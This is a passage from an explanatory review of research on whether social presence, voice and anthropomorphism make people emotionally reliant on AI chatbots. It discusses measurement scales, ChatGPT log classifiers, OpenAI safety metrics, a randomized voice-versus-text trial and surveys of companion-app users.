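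Anthropomorphism may instead affect how strongly other factors are connected. Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang studied people with attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry about rejection in human relationships. Their paper, covered in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, treats emotional attachment as a mediator (a link in a chain) and anthropomorphism as a moderator (something that makes a link stronger or weaker). People with attachment anxiety reported more problematic use, partly alongside stronger attachment to the chatbot, and the pattern was clearest among those who tended to see AI as humanlike.

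If that is right, the same sense of presence could matter a lot for one user and hardly at all for another. The idea of a one-sided bond also fits chatbots less well than it fits television. A newsreader has never heard of the viewer, while a companion chatbot may store the user's name, job and family quarrels, although it isn't clear that this amounts to knowing the user.

### Questionnaires about need and loss of control

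Researchers use three main kinds of questionnaire to measure the longer-term pattern. Addiction questionnaires cover loss of control and harm, attachment questionnaires cover closeness and anxiety, and other reliance questionnaires mostly cover handing over tasks and decisions. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, compares ten instruments and warns that those with similar names differ greatly in content.

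*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these scales, which were given to 981 people in an accompanying trial. Both are scored as an average from 1 to 5. The nine-item Affective Dependence Scale covers an intense longing for a partner, putting oneself second, loss of autonomy, self-deception and negative feelings. It comes from research on relationships between people, so it raises the same difficulty as the older presence questionnaires when applied to a chatbot, which may have no wishes for a user to put before their own.

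The trial's other scale, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, covers preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and using the chatbot to change one's mood. These come from research on behavioural addiction, where preoccupation means that an activity dominates someone's thoughts and withdrawal means feeling bad without it. A student who relies on ChatGPT for essays could have some of these symptoms without relying on it emotionally. Yan lists a second questionnaire with the same name, so researchers need to specify which one they used.

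The table includes these two scales and four others that researchers have written for AI.

| Questionnaire | What it covers | Difficulty in using it for emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Affective Dependence Scale | Longing, loss of autonomy, self-deception | Written about human partners |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | Preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control | Includes dependence on ChatGPT for work or study |
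| AI Attachment Scale | Emotional attachment to AI | Attachment can exist without loss of control |
| EHARS | Attachment anxiety and avoidance towards AI | Covers a style of relating, not dependence |
| CAIDS | Poorly controlled use of conversational AI | Has little on the relationship |
| AIDep-22 | Attachment, reliance and loss of control | One total can mix all three |

A high attachment score on EHARS can reflect either anxiety, which means wanting reassurance from the AI and worrying about not getting it, or avoidance, which means being uncomfortable with closeness to it. Only anxiety looks much like reliance, and even that doesn't show whether the person has trouble stopping their use of the AI.

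Papers can also describe the same scale differently. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* describes the Dependence on Artificial Intelligence scale as covering emotional reliance among undergraduates. Yan calls it a short measure of general dependence and thinks it may not distinguish dependence from heavy academic use of AI.

Phang and colleagues asked ChatGPT users how far they agreed with several statements about the chatbot. One, that being without ChatGPT for a while would upset them, is about distress at its absence. "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" concerns the relationship, and "ChatGPT displays human-like sensitivity" is closer to anthropomorphism. Someone could agree with the last two without agreeing with the first.

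None of these questionnaires has an established score above which a chatbot user counts as dependent. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4 is high in the sense that the person mostly chose answers towards the dependent end. But when researchers call a score high, they usually mean only that it is higher than other participants' scores, and the top tenth of a sample may still average below 3. A small change in the average may also reflect a single answer, since moving one answer by one point on the nine-item scale changes the average by 1 ÷ 9, or about 0.11.

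To set a meaningful threshold, researchers would have to compare scores with independent evidence of harm, such as neglected work or repeated failed attempts to stop. Yan found little evidence linking scores to such harm.

### Testing whether two scales measure different things

Suppose a researcher gives users of companion chatbots a presence scale and a reliance scale, and the scores correlate at 0.60. People who feel more presence may rely on the chatbot more. The two scales may also partly measure the same thing, which would make the correlation weaker evidence of a link between presence and reliance.

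Discriminant validity is evidence that two scales measure different things. Low reliability can make two versions of one idea look distinct, so researchers first correct the correlation for it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

If the reliabilities in this invented example are 0.90 and 0.85, the corrected correlation is 0.60 ÷ √(0.90 × 0.85), or about 0.69. Squaring that shows that presence and reliance share about 47% of their variation, so the two scales don't measure the same thing. A common rule of thumb is to doubt that two scales measure different things when the corrected correlation passes about 0.85.

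With 200 participants, a 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation would run from about 0.50 to 0.68. Dividing both ends by the same correction gives about 0.58 to 0.78, which is still below 0.85. With 30 participants, the corrected upper end would be well above 0.85.

Some of the shared 47% may come from how the items are worded. "I feel that the chatbot is there for me" could mean that the chatbot seems present, or that it is dependable in a crisis. If a presence scale includes an item like this, people who rely on the chatbot will agree with it because they find the chatbot dependable, which raises the correlation. Researchers can drop such items and see how far the correlation falls. They can also use confirmatory factor analysis to check whether two factors fit the answers clearly better than one.

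An experiment would be a stronger test, because presence and reliance should respond to different events. Switching from a flat voice to a natural one might raise presence within minutes, but it shouldn't make users need the chatbot by the end of the session. A week without the app should distress a reliant user even though no conversation is taking place. If the two scores rose and fell together in both situations, the scales would probably be measuring the same thing.

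Yan found that studies often report whether the items on a scale correlate with each other, but much less often whether reliance, attachment and impaired control are distinct. Correlation between items can't show this, since items about missing the chatbot, liking it and using it too much could have a high Cronbach's alpha just because the same enthusiastic users agree with all of them.

### Two reviews of the evidence

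Two reviews published in 2026 conclude that researchers use words such as attachment, dependence and addiction too loosely. Yan's review covers 51 peer-reviewed records, of which 22 are first-hand studies of people's use or its correlates. Yan rated 16 of those 22 as weak evidence about cause and effect, six as moderate and none as strong. The 16 weak studies include all nine that were classed as studies of causes or outcomes.

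Yan concludes that frequent use, reliance or attachment shouldn't count as dependence unless there is also impaired control or harm. Distress alone doesn't meet this standard, so a user who is miserable during an outage but otherwise lives normally might be emotionally reliant without being dependent in Yan's sense. The evidence supports monitoring the problem, but not setting clinical thresholds.

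Yan also proposes distinguishing between what people want from a chatbot and how well they control their use. Someone may want comfort or help with work, and may control either kind of use well or badly. This distinction is sensible, although Yan offers it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The other review, by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, is narrower, applying strict definitions of attachment and addiction to 12 original studies of robots and chatbots. As Dolan reports, they found that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They also distinguish social presence from attachment, companionship and parasocial bonds. One of the 12 studies illustrates why a single label is not enough. Among student users of Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social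 support from the chatbot.

Neither review has full records of its original searches, so other researchers can't check what the searches missed. Yan selected and coded all the studies alone, and many of them used students, often in China. The 12 studies in Impram and colleagues' review cover physical robots as well as software, and two had not been peer reviewed.

Some users' own accounts fit the stricter definition quite well, so a lack of proof doesn't mean that nobody becomes dependent. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes people who thought about the chatbot at the expense of other activities, tried to quit and failed, and felt distressed when they couldn't use it. The most common type involved absorption in fictional role play, which users sometimes preferred to ordinary life. These accounts make it hard to deny that the problem exists,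 but they can't show how common it is. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, so researchers borrow criteria from gambling, gaming and internet use.

### Looking for reliance in conversation logs

Questionnaires depend on people noticing and admitting their own habits. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, tried to avoid this by running classifiers on ChatGPT conversations, without any human reading them. Each classifier was a language model instructed to say whether a conversation contained a particular feature, answering yes, no or unsure.

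The 25 classifiers ran in two stages. Five broad ones checked each conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If a relevant one was positive, more specific classifiers ran, of which twelve covered the user's messages, six covered the chatbot's and two covered an exchange between them. This saved a lot of computing on conversations about recipes and code, but if the first stage missed an emotional conversation, the specific classifiers never ran on it.

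The specific classifiers covered several ideas that researchers tend to confuse. One detected anthropomorphism, meaning that users attributed human qualities to the chatbot. Others detected affection, requests for support and a preference for the chatbot over people. The classifier closest to emotional reliance was "distress from unavailability". Its instructions also included frustration when the chatbot failed to serve the user's purpose, so an angry message about a broken spreadsheet formula could in principle qualify.

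Logs also don't directly record how people react while the chatbot is unavailable, which is when need is easiest to see. If someone lies awake because ChatGPT is down, the logs won't show it unless that person mentions it later.

Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations and compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature. "Power users" had been among the 1,000 users who sent the most voice messages on at least one day. The control group was a random sample of voice users. Every classifier was positive more often for the power users, in some cases more than twice as often.

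The researchers then looked at around 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For each classifier, they ranked the users by the share of their conversations that it flagged. For most classifiers, this share was at or near zero for most users, often below 1%. It rose steeply only in the top tenth of users, and passed 50% for a small number of them.

So emotional use was concentrated even within a group chosen for heavy use. Phang and colleagues sorted the users separately for each classifier, so the finding doesn't identify a single top tenth who were emotionally reliant in every respect. For example, someone who often shared problems might never have expressed distress at losing access.

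They also followed power users with at least 14 days of activity. For most, the share of flagged conversations stayed level or fell, but it rose for a small group. The tracking began only after people had become heavy users, so it doesn't show how the habit formed. A rise could also have come from the chatbot's behaviour or from an event in the person's life, such as a divorce.

The survey results were less dramatic, with power users and controls giving broadly similar answers. The 4,076 respondents included 1,743 power users and 2,333 controls. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if it changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode had started on phones, so it may have missed many of the most relevant users.

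About 400 people had both survey answers and enough English conversations to compare. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations that the classifiers flagged for affection, human qualities and seeking support. This is reasonable evidence that the classifiers detected something real, but a correlation with friendship doesn't show that they measure need.

In a separate set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. Voice may encourage emotional conversation, but people who already want it may also choose to speak.

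A survey of ordinary chatbot users will include very few people who rely heavily on the chatbot for emotional support, so the correlation between presence and reliance will mostly reflect differences between those who hardly rely on it and those who rely on it a little. To learn whether presence matters in the same way for the heaviest emotional users, researchers need to recruit them on purpose.

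### How OpenAI defines and reports it

OpenAI has used the term "emotional reliance" in its safety testing since October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" to the detriment of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. This definition is narrower than needing a chatbot to manage one's feelings. A man who types his worries to a chatbot every night would not clearly qualify if he still saw his friends and went to work.

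OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The user estimate equals 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one or two of them on average.

The wording changes slightly, from attachment at the expense of other things in the definition to heightened attachment in the estimate. The estimate also covers only one week, so it can't distinguish a bad few days from a lasting pattern, and it counts only what people reveal in their messages. The 24% of American companion users who said they would miss talking to AI a lot were answering a much milder question, and they came from a group that already used chatbots for company.

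OpenAI acknowledges that rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users are emotionally reliant on a chatbot. A system that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 of the other 99,900 would flag 150 people, or 0.15% of users. Nearly half of those flags would be mistakes, even though the system wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand of the users who were not reliant.

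OpenAI's regular safety scores measure whether a model's replies follow the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence, which is different from measuring a user's sense of presence or emotional reliance. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* introduced the test. In a later version, described in *GPT-5.6* (2026), simulated users hold long conversations designed to draw out bad replies. In August 2026, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in the emotional reliance test followed the rules, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the new model online.

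OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says that the model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships with it. With users under 18, it should also avoid romantic role play and presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the under-18 test of emotional reliance.

These scores measure the chatbot's replies, not the user's state. A chatbot could follow every rule, including suggesting that the user call a friend and declining to play a romantic partner, and the user might still be unable to sleep without talking to it.

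## Does giving a chatbot a voice make users more dependent or lonelier?

If a voice makes people feel more presence, and presence makes them rely on a chatbot, then people given a voice chatbot should come to rely on it more than people given a text one. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a four-week study in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to text or to one of two voices, and detected no significant effect of the assigned version on emotional dependence, problematic use, loneliness or contact with other people. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

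Those results come from a paper revised in October 2025. In the first version, released that March, voice seemed to protect people against loneliness and dependence, at least if they didn't use it much. Both versions describe the same trial, and the apparent advantage of voice probably came from a statistical adjustment that can create such an advantage where none exists.

### How the trial worked

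The three modes were text, a neutral voice that was fairly formal, and an engaging voice that was more expressive. Fang and colleagues also varied the conversations, letting some people discuss anything and giving others a daily prompt on either a personal or a non-personal subject. Combining the three modes with the three kinds of conversation made nine groups, averaging 109 people each. The researchers asked everyone to spend at least five minutes a day with the chatbot, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*.

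The trial's closest test of medium richness is its comparison of text with the neutral voice. The engaging voice added a warmer manner as well as sound, and Telari and colleagues found that a warm manner can make people feel closer to a chatbot even in plain text. Fang and colleagues analyzed the trial's conversations and found that the chatbot behaved differently across the groups, so even the neutral voice differed from text in more than sound.

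They measured four outcomes, each with an existing questionnaire.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, eight-item version | 1 to 4 | How often a person feels left out or short of company |
| Contact with people | Lubben Social Network Scale, six-item version | 0 to 5 | How many relatives and friends a person hears from, confides in and could ask for help |
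| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | Longing, loss of autonomy and related feelings |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | Preoccupation, withdrawal and loss of control |

A higher score is better on the Lubben scale and worse on the other three. The Lubben scale counts the people someone is in touch with, not the hours they spend together. Someone who used to see three friends every week and now sees them once a month could give the same answers. The scale could therefore fail to show that a chatbot is reducing the time someone spends with other people, particularly over four weeks.

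### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for each person's starting score lowers the detectable difference to about 0.13 if starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, which is plausible for loneliness over a month. The trial is decent evidence that a few minutes a day of voice chat doesn't make people much more dependent or much lonelier than the same routine in text.

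It is much weaker evidence against the idea that voice increases social presence, which in turn increases reliance, because that idea predicts only a small effect. If voice raised presence by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of presence raised reliance by 0.3, voice would raise reliance by only 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size by comparing final scores would take about 1,900 people in each group.

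Fang and colleagues also did not use a standard presence scale, so we can't tell whether the step from voice to presence or the step from presence to dependence failed, if either did. The voices may not have felt more present than text by the end of the month, as Walther's theory would predict once people have had time to adapt. Or people may have felt the extra presence without coming to need the chatbot.

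Averages can also hide harm to a small number of people. Most participants' dependence scores stayed low. If a voice made 1% of users badly dependent, raising their scores by two points on the five-point scale, the average would rise by only 0.02 points, and each voice group would contain about three such people. A trial of this size could not detect so small a change in the average. In logs of heavy ChatGPT users, emotional use does appear to be concentrated in a small minority.

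### The people who used it more

The clearest pattern in the trial was that heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot. AI Frontiers describes total time as the best predictor of emotional engagement with ChatGPT.

"Heavier" is relative here, since most participants used the chatbot far less than someone in a nightly relationship with an AI companion would. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, less than the five minutes the researchers had asked for. The neutral voice group averaged 5.56 minutes and the engaging voice group 6.16, or about 43 minutes a week. By comparison, Manoli and colleagues recruited Replika and ChatGPT users who spent more than three hours a week on their chatbots.

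This finding is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because the trial randomly assigned who got a voice but let participants choose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot for longer and finished the month lonelier because of the break-up. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove this problem, since the break-up came later.

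The trial offers a partial check on whether time spent with the chatbot increased loneliness. People given the neutral voice used the chatbot for 28% longer than people given text, and those given the engaging voice used it for 42% longer. Because participants were assigned to these groups at random, the extra use can't be explained by the voice users having been lonelier to begin with. If extra use causes loneliness, the voice groups should have ended up lonelier than the text group, but Fang and colleagues found no significant sign of this.

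The check is too imprecise to rule out a large effect of extra daily use on loneliness. The engaging voice added only 1.81 minutes a day, and a simple comparison of two groups this size has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations. Even if the groups had ended up equally lonely, each extra daily minute could still be adding around 0.08 standard deviations of loneliness. At that rate, ten extra minutes would add 0.8, which would be a very large effect. The check also assumes that the voice affected loneliness only by lengthening the conversations. If people found the voice comforting, that benefit could have offset some harm from the extra time.

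All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial can compare chatbots with each other but not with using no chatbot. If everyone had become slightly lonelier, the cause could have been ChatGPT, the time of year or filling in questionnaires. Other trials have included a group without a chatbot, and their results differ. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no simple overall effect on loneliness among 183 people. In a 28-day study of 12,365 people, covered by Fortune (2026), loneliness rose among the chatbot users.

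### Why the first version favoured voice

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in its original abstract that voice chatbots at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text. The advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially for the neutral voice. The companion paper by Phang and colleagues links voice to better emotional well-being, with the qualification "when controlling for usage duration", meaning that voice users were compared with text users who had spent about the same time on the chatbot.

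That comparison may not be fair, because the voice itself changed how long people talked, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the randomization. The invented figures below show how. In them, half of the people in each group have a strong need for company and half have a weak one. The voice adds two minutes to everybody's daily use but has no effect on dependence.

| Group | Need for company | Minutes a day | Dependence score |
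|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Weak | 4 | 1.2 |
| Text | Strong | 6 | 2.0 |
| Voice | Weak | 6 | 1.2 |
| Voice | Strong | 8 | 2.0 |

The average dependence score is 1.6 in both groups, which correctly shows that the voice had no effect. Among people who talked for six minutes a day, however, the text users score 2.0 and the voice users score 1.2. The voice looks highly protective in this comparison because the text users have a strong need for company and the voice users have little. Random assignment had balanced the two kinds of people across the groups, but comparing only people who talked for the same number of minutes removes that balance.

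Regression does the same thing with everybody at once. In its simplest form, with one straight-line relationship between minutes and dependence, the calculation is:

adjusted difference = raw difference − (extra dependence per minute × extra minutes in the voice group)

In the example, dependence rises by 0.8 points over two minutes within each group, or 0.4 per minute. The adjusted difference is therefore 0 − (0.4 × 2), or −0.8.

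This could have happened in the trial, because voice users talked for longer and people who talked for longer were more dependent. If each extra daily minute went with, say, 0.05 points more dependence, the adjustment would make the engaging voice look 0.05 × 1.81, or about 0.09 points, better than text, even if the two groups had finished with identical averages. The first version's models also let the effect of the voice vary with use, but that doesn't remove the problem. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of any condition, which is what one would expect if the voice had made little difference.

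The adjustment is meant to estimate how a voice would affect people if it didn't also lengthen their conversations. This requires assuming that people who talk for the same time in the two groups are otherwise alike, and the example shows why they probably aren't. It would be safer to have everyone talk for a fixed time, such as ten minutes, though a minute of speech and a minute of typing would still contain different amounts of conversation. For someone deciding whether to turn on voice mode, the unadjusted comparison is more useful, because the extra minutes are part of how the voice affects them.

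Adjusting for factors determined before the trial began, such as age or initial loneliness, doesn't cause this problem, because the voice can't have affected them. It also usually makes the estimate more precise.

The first version also reported differences by type of conversation, but the revised abstract reports no significant effect of conversation type either. In the first version, personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended chat, and non-personal topics were associated with more emotional dependence among heavy users. The result for non-personal topics is surprising and may not be real. If it is, one possible explanation is that people who rely on ChatGPT for every practical decision lose confidence in their own judgment.

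### What people told the chatbot, and what they thought of it

In the trial, people disclosed more about themselves in text than in voice. In logs of ordinary ChatGPT use, by contrast, most of the emotion classifiers flagged voice conversations far more often than text ones. The two measures differ, but this contrast could arise if people who already want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The trial assigned voice or text at random, so that tendency couldn't affect its comparison. People may also disclose more in text because nobody nearby can overhear them typing.

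The logs also don't fit neatly with the idea that a richer medium makes conversations more emotional. When Phang and colleagues collected them in late 2024, ChatGPT had two voice modes. Standard Voice Mode turned the user's speech into text, sent the text to a language model and read out the reply. Advanced Voice Mode used a single model that took in and produced sound, so it could in principle respond to a sigh or a shaky voice. Yet the classifiers flagged conversations in the standard mode slightly more often. Phang and colleagues suggest that people had not yet got used to the advanced mode, which was new. That is possible, but the two modes may also have attracted different users.

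Dependence was more closely associated with how participants saw the chatbot than with whether it spoke. In exploratory analyses, participants tended to be more dependent on the chatbot if they trusted it more, found it more attractive as a social partner or felt that it shared their emotions. The revised abstract keeps the results for trust and social attraction, and also links both to problematic use. These ratings are the closest the trial came to measuring social presence, and shared emotion in particular resembles the psychological involvement part of presence.

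These findings don't show that feeling close to a chatbot causes dependence. Fang and colleagues did not assign people to trust the chatbot, and people who have come to need it may think well of it for that reason. General enthusiasm for ChatGPT could also raise all of these ratings.

In another exploratory result from the first version, people whose chatbot had a voice of a different gender from their own reported more loneliness and more dependence at the end. The researchers examined many characteristics of users and chatbots, and with that many comparisons, a few will look important by chance. This result needs a new trial designed to test it before anyone proposes a romantic explanation.

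### Imagining a companion in the room

Few other experiments compare voice with text and then measure reliance or loneliness. Holmberg and colleagues, for example, assigned people to type or talk, but they measured anthropomorphism after a mental health assessment, which is weak evidence of whether people would become emotionally reliant on the chatbot over the following month.

The experiments that come closest to testing the whole chain involve augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a view of the user's surroundings, usually through a phone camera. Some companion apps use it to show a three-dimensional character in the user's living room. Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria studied its effects in the journal *Psychology & Marketing*, as Petrova (2026) describes in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*.

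The researchers began with public comments about Replika on Reddit, YouTube and Trustpilot. Many users said the chatbot lifted their mood or helped them through a difficult time. Others had drifted away from people, including one who wrote, "I am hardly left with any time to talk to my friends". Such comments show that some users blame the chatbot for lost friendships, but people who post about an app aren't typical users, and we can't tell from their posts how many users have had the opposite experience.

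In their first experiment, the researchers asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and wanting to chat with a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot that replied with empathy and emotive language, and the rest read about one with more generic replies. Students who imagined the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better in themselves but less connected to the people around them. They also felt closer to the chatbot, and in the researchers' analysis this closeness accounted for both effects.

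The second experiment, with 350 students, also varied the medium (Petrova, 2026, *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*). Some students imagined texting the chatbot on an ordinary screen, while others watched a video demonstration of augmented reality and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in their own room. The combination of augmented reality and empathy produced the strongest feelings of closeness, the largest expected improvement in mood and the largest drop in desire for offline contact.

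The theory predicts this pattern, in which a richer medium leads to more closeness and then to less interest in other people. But nobody in either experiment used a chatbot. Petrova's later article describes participants who "withdrew from real-world human interactions", but the students had no opportunity to do so. They only rated how they expected to feel after a hypothetical conversation.

People often overestimate how strongly an event will affect their feelings, and the scenario may have encouraged this. Students who have just imagined being lonely with a sympathetic companion beside them can probably guess why the next questions are about friends and family. The common belief that machines replace people would be enough to produce their answers. The study does show that students expect an embodied companion to engage them more and make them less interested in being with other people,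 and that expectation might affect who tries one.

The result also makes the role of closeness seem more certain than it is. The researchers assigned students to an empathetic or a generic chatbot, and to text or augmented reality, but they could not assign how close students felt to it. Students with vivid imaginations might report more closeness, comfort and withdrawal because they entered into the scenario more fully. The augmented-reality version also changed several things at once, giving the chatbot a visible body and a place in the room, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

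Gupta, Saxena and Kataria recommend that designers consider time limits, or have the chatbot encourage users to see people after an emotional conversation. Time limits would reduce long use, which was associated with worse outcomes in Fang and colleagues' trial. Whether they would help depends on whether the long conversations were causing the loneliness. If lonely people talked for longer because they had nobody else to talk to, a time limit would end the conversation but leave them without company.

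## Do people who feel more presence rely more on the chatbot?

In surveys, people who find a chatbot more humanlike, or who feel more of a bond with it, also tend to score higher on dependence. Some of the correlations are above 0.5, which is strong for psychology. But most of these surveys measured a concept related to social presence, such as anthropomorphism or a parasocial bond. Surveys of companion users that measure both social presence and emotional reliance are hard to find, so most of the evidence is indirect.

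### A presence scale for travel chatbots

One survey did combine a social presence scale with questions about attachment, but it covered chatbots used for travel. Wang, Safeer and Zhou (2026), in *Relational intelligence in AI chatbots*, surveyed 690 Chinese tourists who had used the chatbots on travel platforms such as Ctrip and Fliggy. The five presence items closely resemble the warmth items Gefen and Straub wrote for email. Three more items measure whether people feel emotionally attached, bonded and connected to the chatbots.

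After correction for unreliability, presence and emotional connection correlated at about 0.79, so the two scales share about 62% of their variation. The correlation isn't far below 0.85, the usual upper limit for treating two scales as distinct.

Part of the correlation probably reflects a general liking for the chatbots. Emotional connection also correlated at 0.60 with ease of use, which seems unlikely to make people feel bonded to a booking assistant. Based on the published figures, presence and connection would still correlate at about 0.65 among people who found the chatbots equally easy to use, but at only about 0.28 among people who trusted them equally. Perhaps people trust a chatbot that seems warm, and bond with it because they trust it. Or satisfied customers may give high ratings for both presence and connection.

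Wang and colleagues did not ask about distress or loss of control, so their survey concerns attachment rather than emotional reliance.

### Social presence theory without a presence scale

Huang and Lan (2025), in *Personality Meets the Machine*, studied companion users, starting from social presence theory. They surveyed 103 Chinese users of apps such as Doubao and Xingye, then interviewed eight who had reported relatively high intimacy. According to Petrova, the survey covered five dimensions of intimacy: trust, attachment, self-disclosure, virtual rapport and addiction. None of these is social presence, the sense that somebody is there, though rapport comes closest.

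The survey had no presence scale, so it can't test whether people who feel more presence rely more on the chatbot. It also counts addiction as part of intimacy, so users who report more addiction score as more intimate by definition. Even with a presence scale, the estimate would have been imprecise, because with 103 people a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.47.

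The interviews are more directly relevant to the theory. Some users treated the chatbot like a digital pet, checking in regularly without much emotional investment. Others wanted a logical adviser to help them regulate their thoughts rather than warmth, so if they came to need the chatbot, it was probably not because they felt its presence. One interviewee said, "He's always there, no matter what mood I'm in", which could describe either good company or a reliable service.

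### Seeing the chatbot as humanlike

The most detailed figures for companion users concern anthropomorphism. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited through online communities for companion users. Six items measured how humanlike the chatbot seemed. Another six measured dependence, which is close to emotional reliance and included failed attempts to cut down, irritability or anxiety without the chatbot, and needing it to stay emotionally stable.

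Anthropomorphism and dependence correlated at 0.56, so they share about 31% of their variation. Liu and colleagues also measured need satisfaction, meaning how free, connected and capable people felt while using the chatbot. In a model that used both measures to predict dependence, the coefficient was 0.39 for anthropomorphism and 0.32 for need satisfaction.

Loneliness had almost no association of its own with dependence in this model (0.02), but it seemed to strengthen the link between need satisfaction and dependence, from about 0.23 among less lonely users to about 0.41 among lonelier ones. This pattern was weaker and not statistically significant among the 583 people who mainly used one of five named companion apps. It was strongest among the 83 who mainly used something else, so it may not apply to companion apps in general.

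Some anthropomorphism and dependence items overlap. One anthropomorphism item is that the chatbot can understand and respond appropriately to the user's emotions, and one dependence item is that it "really understands me as a person". People who agree with the first will probably agree with the second, whether or not they are dependent.

This overlap doesn't seem to explain the whole correlation, though. Liu and colleagues tested their model on people whose data they hadn't used to fit it. It accounted for about 28% of the variation in feeling understood and about 30% in failed attempts to cut down. If overlapping wording were the main explanation, the model should have predicted feeling understood much better than failed attempts to cut down.

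### Parasocial bonds that already include need

Surveys of parasocial bonds have a worse problem with overlap. *Effects of attractions and social attributes on peoples’ usage intention* surveyed 1,553 ChatGPT users in China in August 2023 and used parasocial interaction to predict media dependence. But the parasocial items include missing ChatGPT after a long time without it and feeling lost when a chat ends, which are signs of emotional reliance. The media dependence items are mostly about use, such as spending time on ChatGPT and asking it for help. The predictor is therefore a better measure of emotional reliance than the outcome is.

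The coefficients are also unreliable. The paper reports an indirect effect on media dependence, through parasocial interaction, of 0.66 for social attraction and 0.42 for perceived warmth. It reports the same values, to four decimal places, for a different outcome, the intention to keep using ChatGPT. The reported correlations between its main concepts are 0.25 to 0.45, too low to produce an indirect effect of 0.66 in any ordinary model. The association may well be real, but we can't tell from these figures how strong it is.

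Fröbel, Louis and Kenning (2026) surveyed 280 Replika users and 274 Character.AI users for *On the Dark Side of AI Companions*. They studied parasocial preference, which means preferring a relationship with a chatbot to other relationships. Parasocial preference predicted poor control over thoughts about the chatbot and use of it, with coefficients of 0.88 and 0.95.

A standardised coefficient of 0.88 would account for at least 77% of the variation in poor control, but the paper's figure for the whole model is 56%. The coefficients may not be standardised, or some of the figures may be wrong. Even 56% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75, which is high enough to suggest that the measures may overlap. Liu and colleagues, for instance, counted putting the chatbot ahead of real people as a symptom of dependence, not as a separate predictor.

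### Feeling supported

The largest survey in this area, published in *Technology in Society* in 2026, measured perceived emotional support rather than social presence. It covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. At least a third of them reported some behaviour related to attachment, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals. osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds* reports that 35% missed the chatbot after a period without it.

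Perceived emotional support was the strongest predictor of attachment, and attachment was strongly associated with signs of dependence. Support included feeling less lonely, being free from judgement and having a sense of privacy. About 57% of respondents valued exchanges without judgement, and 68% felt a sense of privacy.

More presence may not increase this kind of support. People usually feel that a conversation is private when nobody else is listening, and they may confide in a chatbot because it *doesn't* feel like a person who could judge them. If so, a chatbot that feels more like a social being could lose part of what attaches people to it. The survey didn't measure presence, so it can't show whether this happens.

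People with larger social networks were also more attached to their chatbots, which the researchers had not expected. So people can become attached to a chatbot even when they have others to talk to.

### Feeling noticed by an unfamiliar chatbot

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring social presence in companion users. It surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI. One scale measured mutual awareness, which closely resembles the co-presence part of social presence, with items such as "I had the feeling that the AI knew I was there". A separate parasocial scale measured liking the chatbot and feeling comfortable with it, as with a friend.

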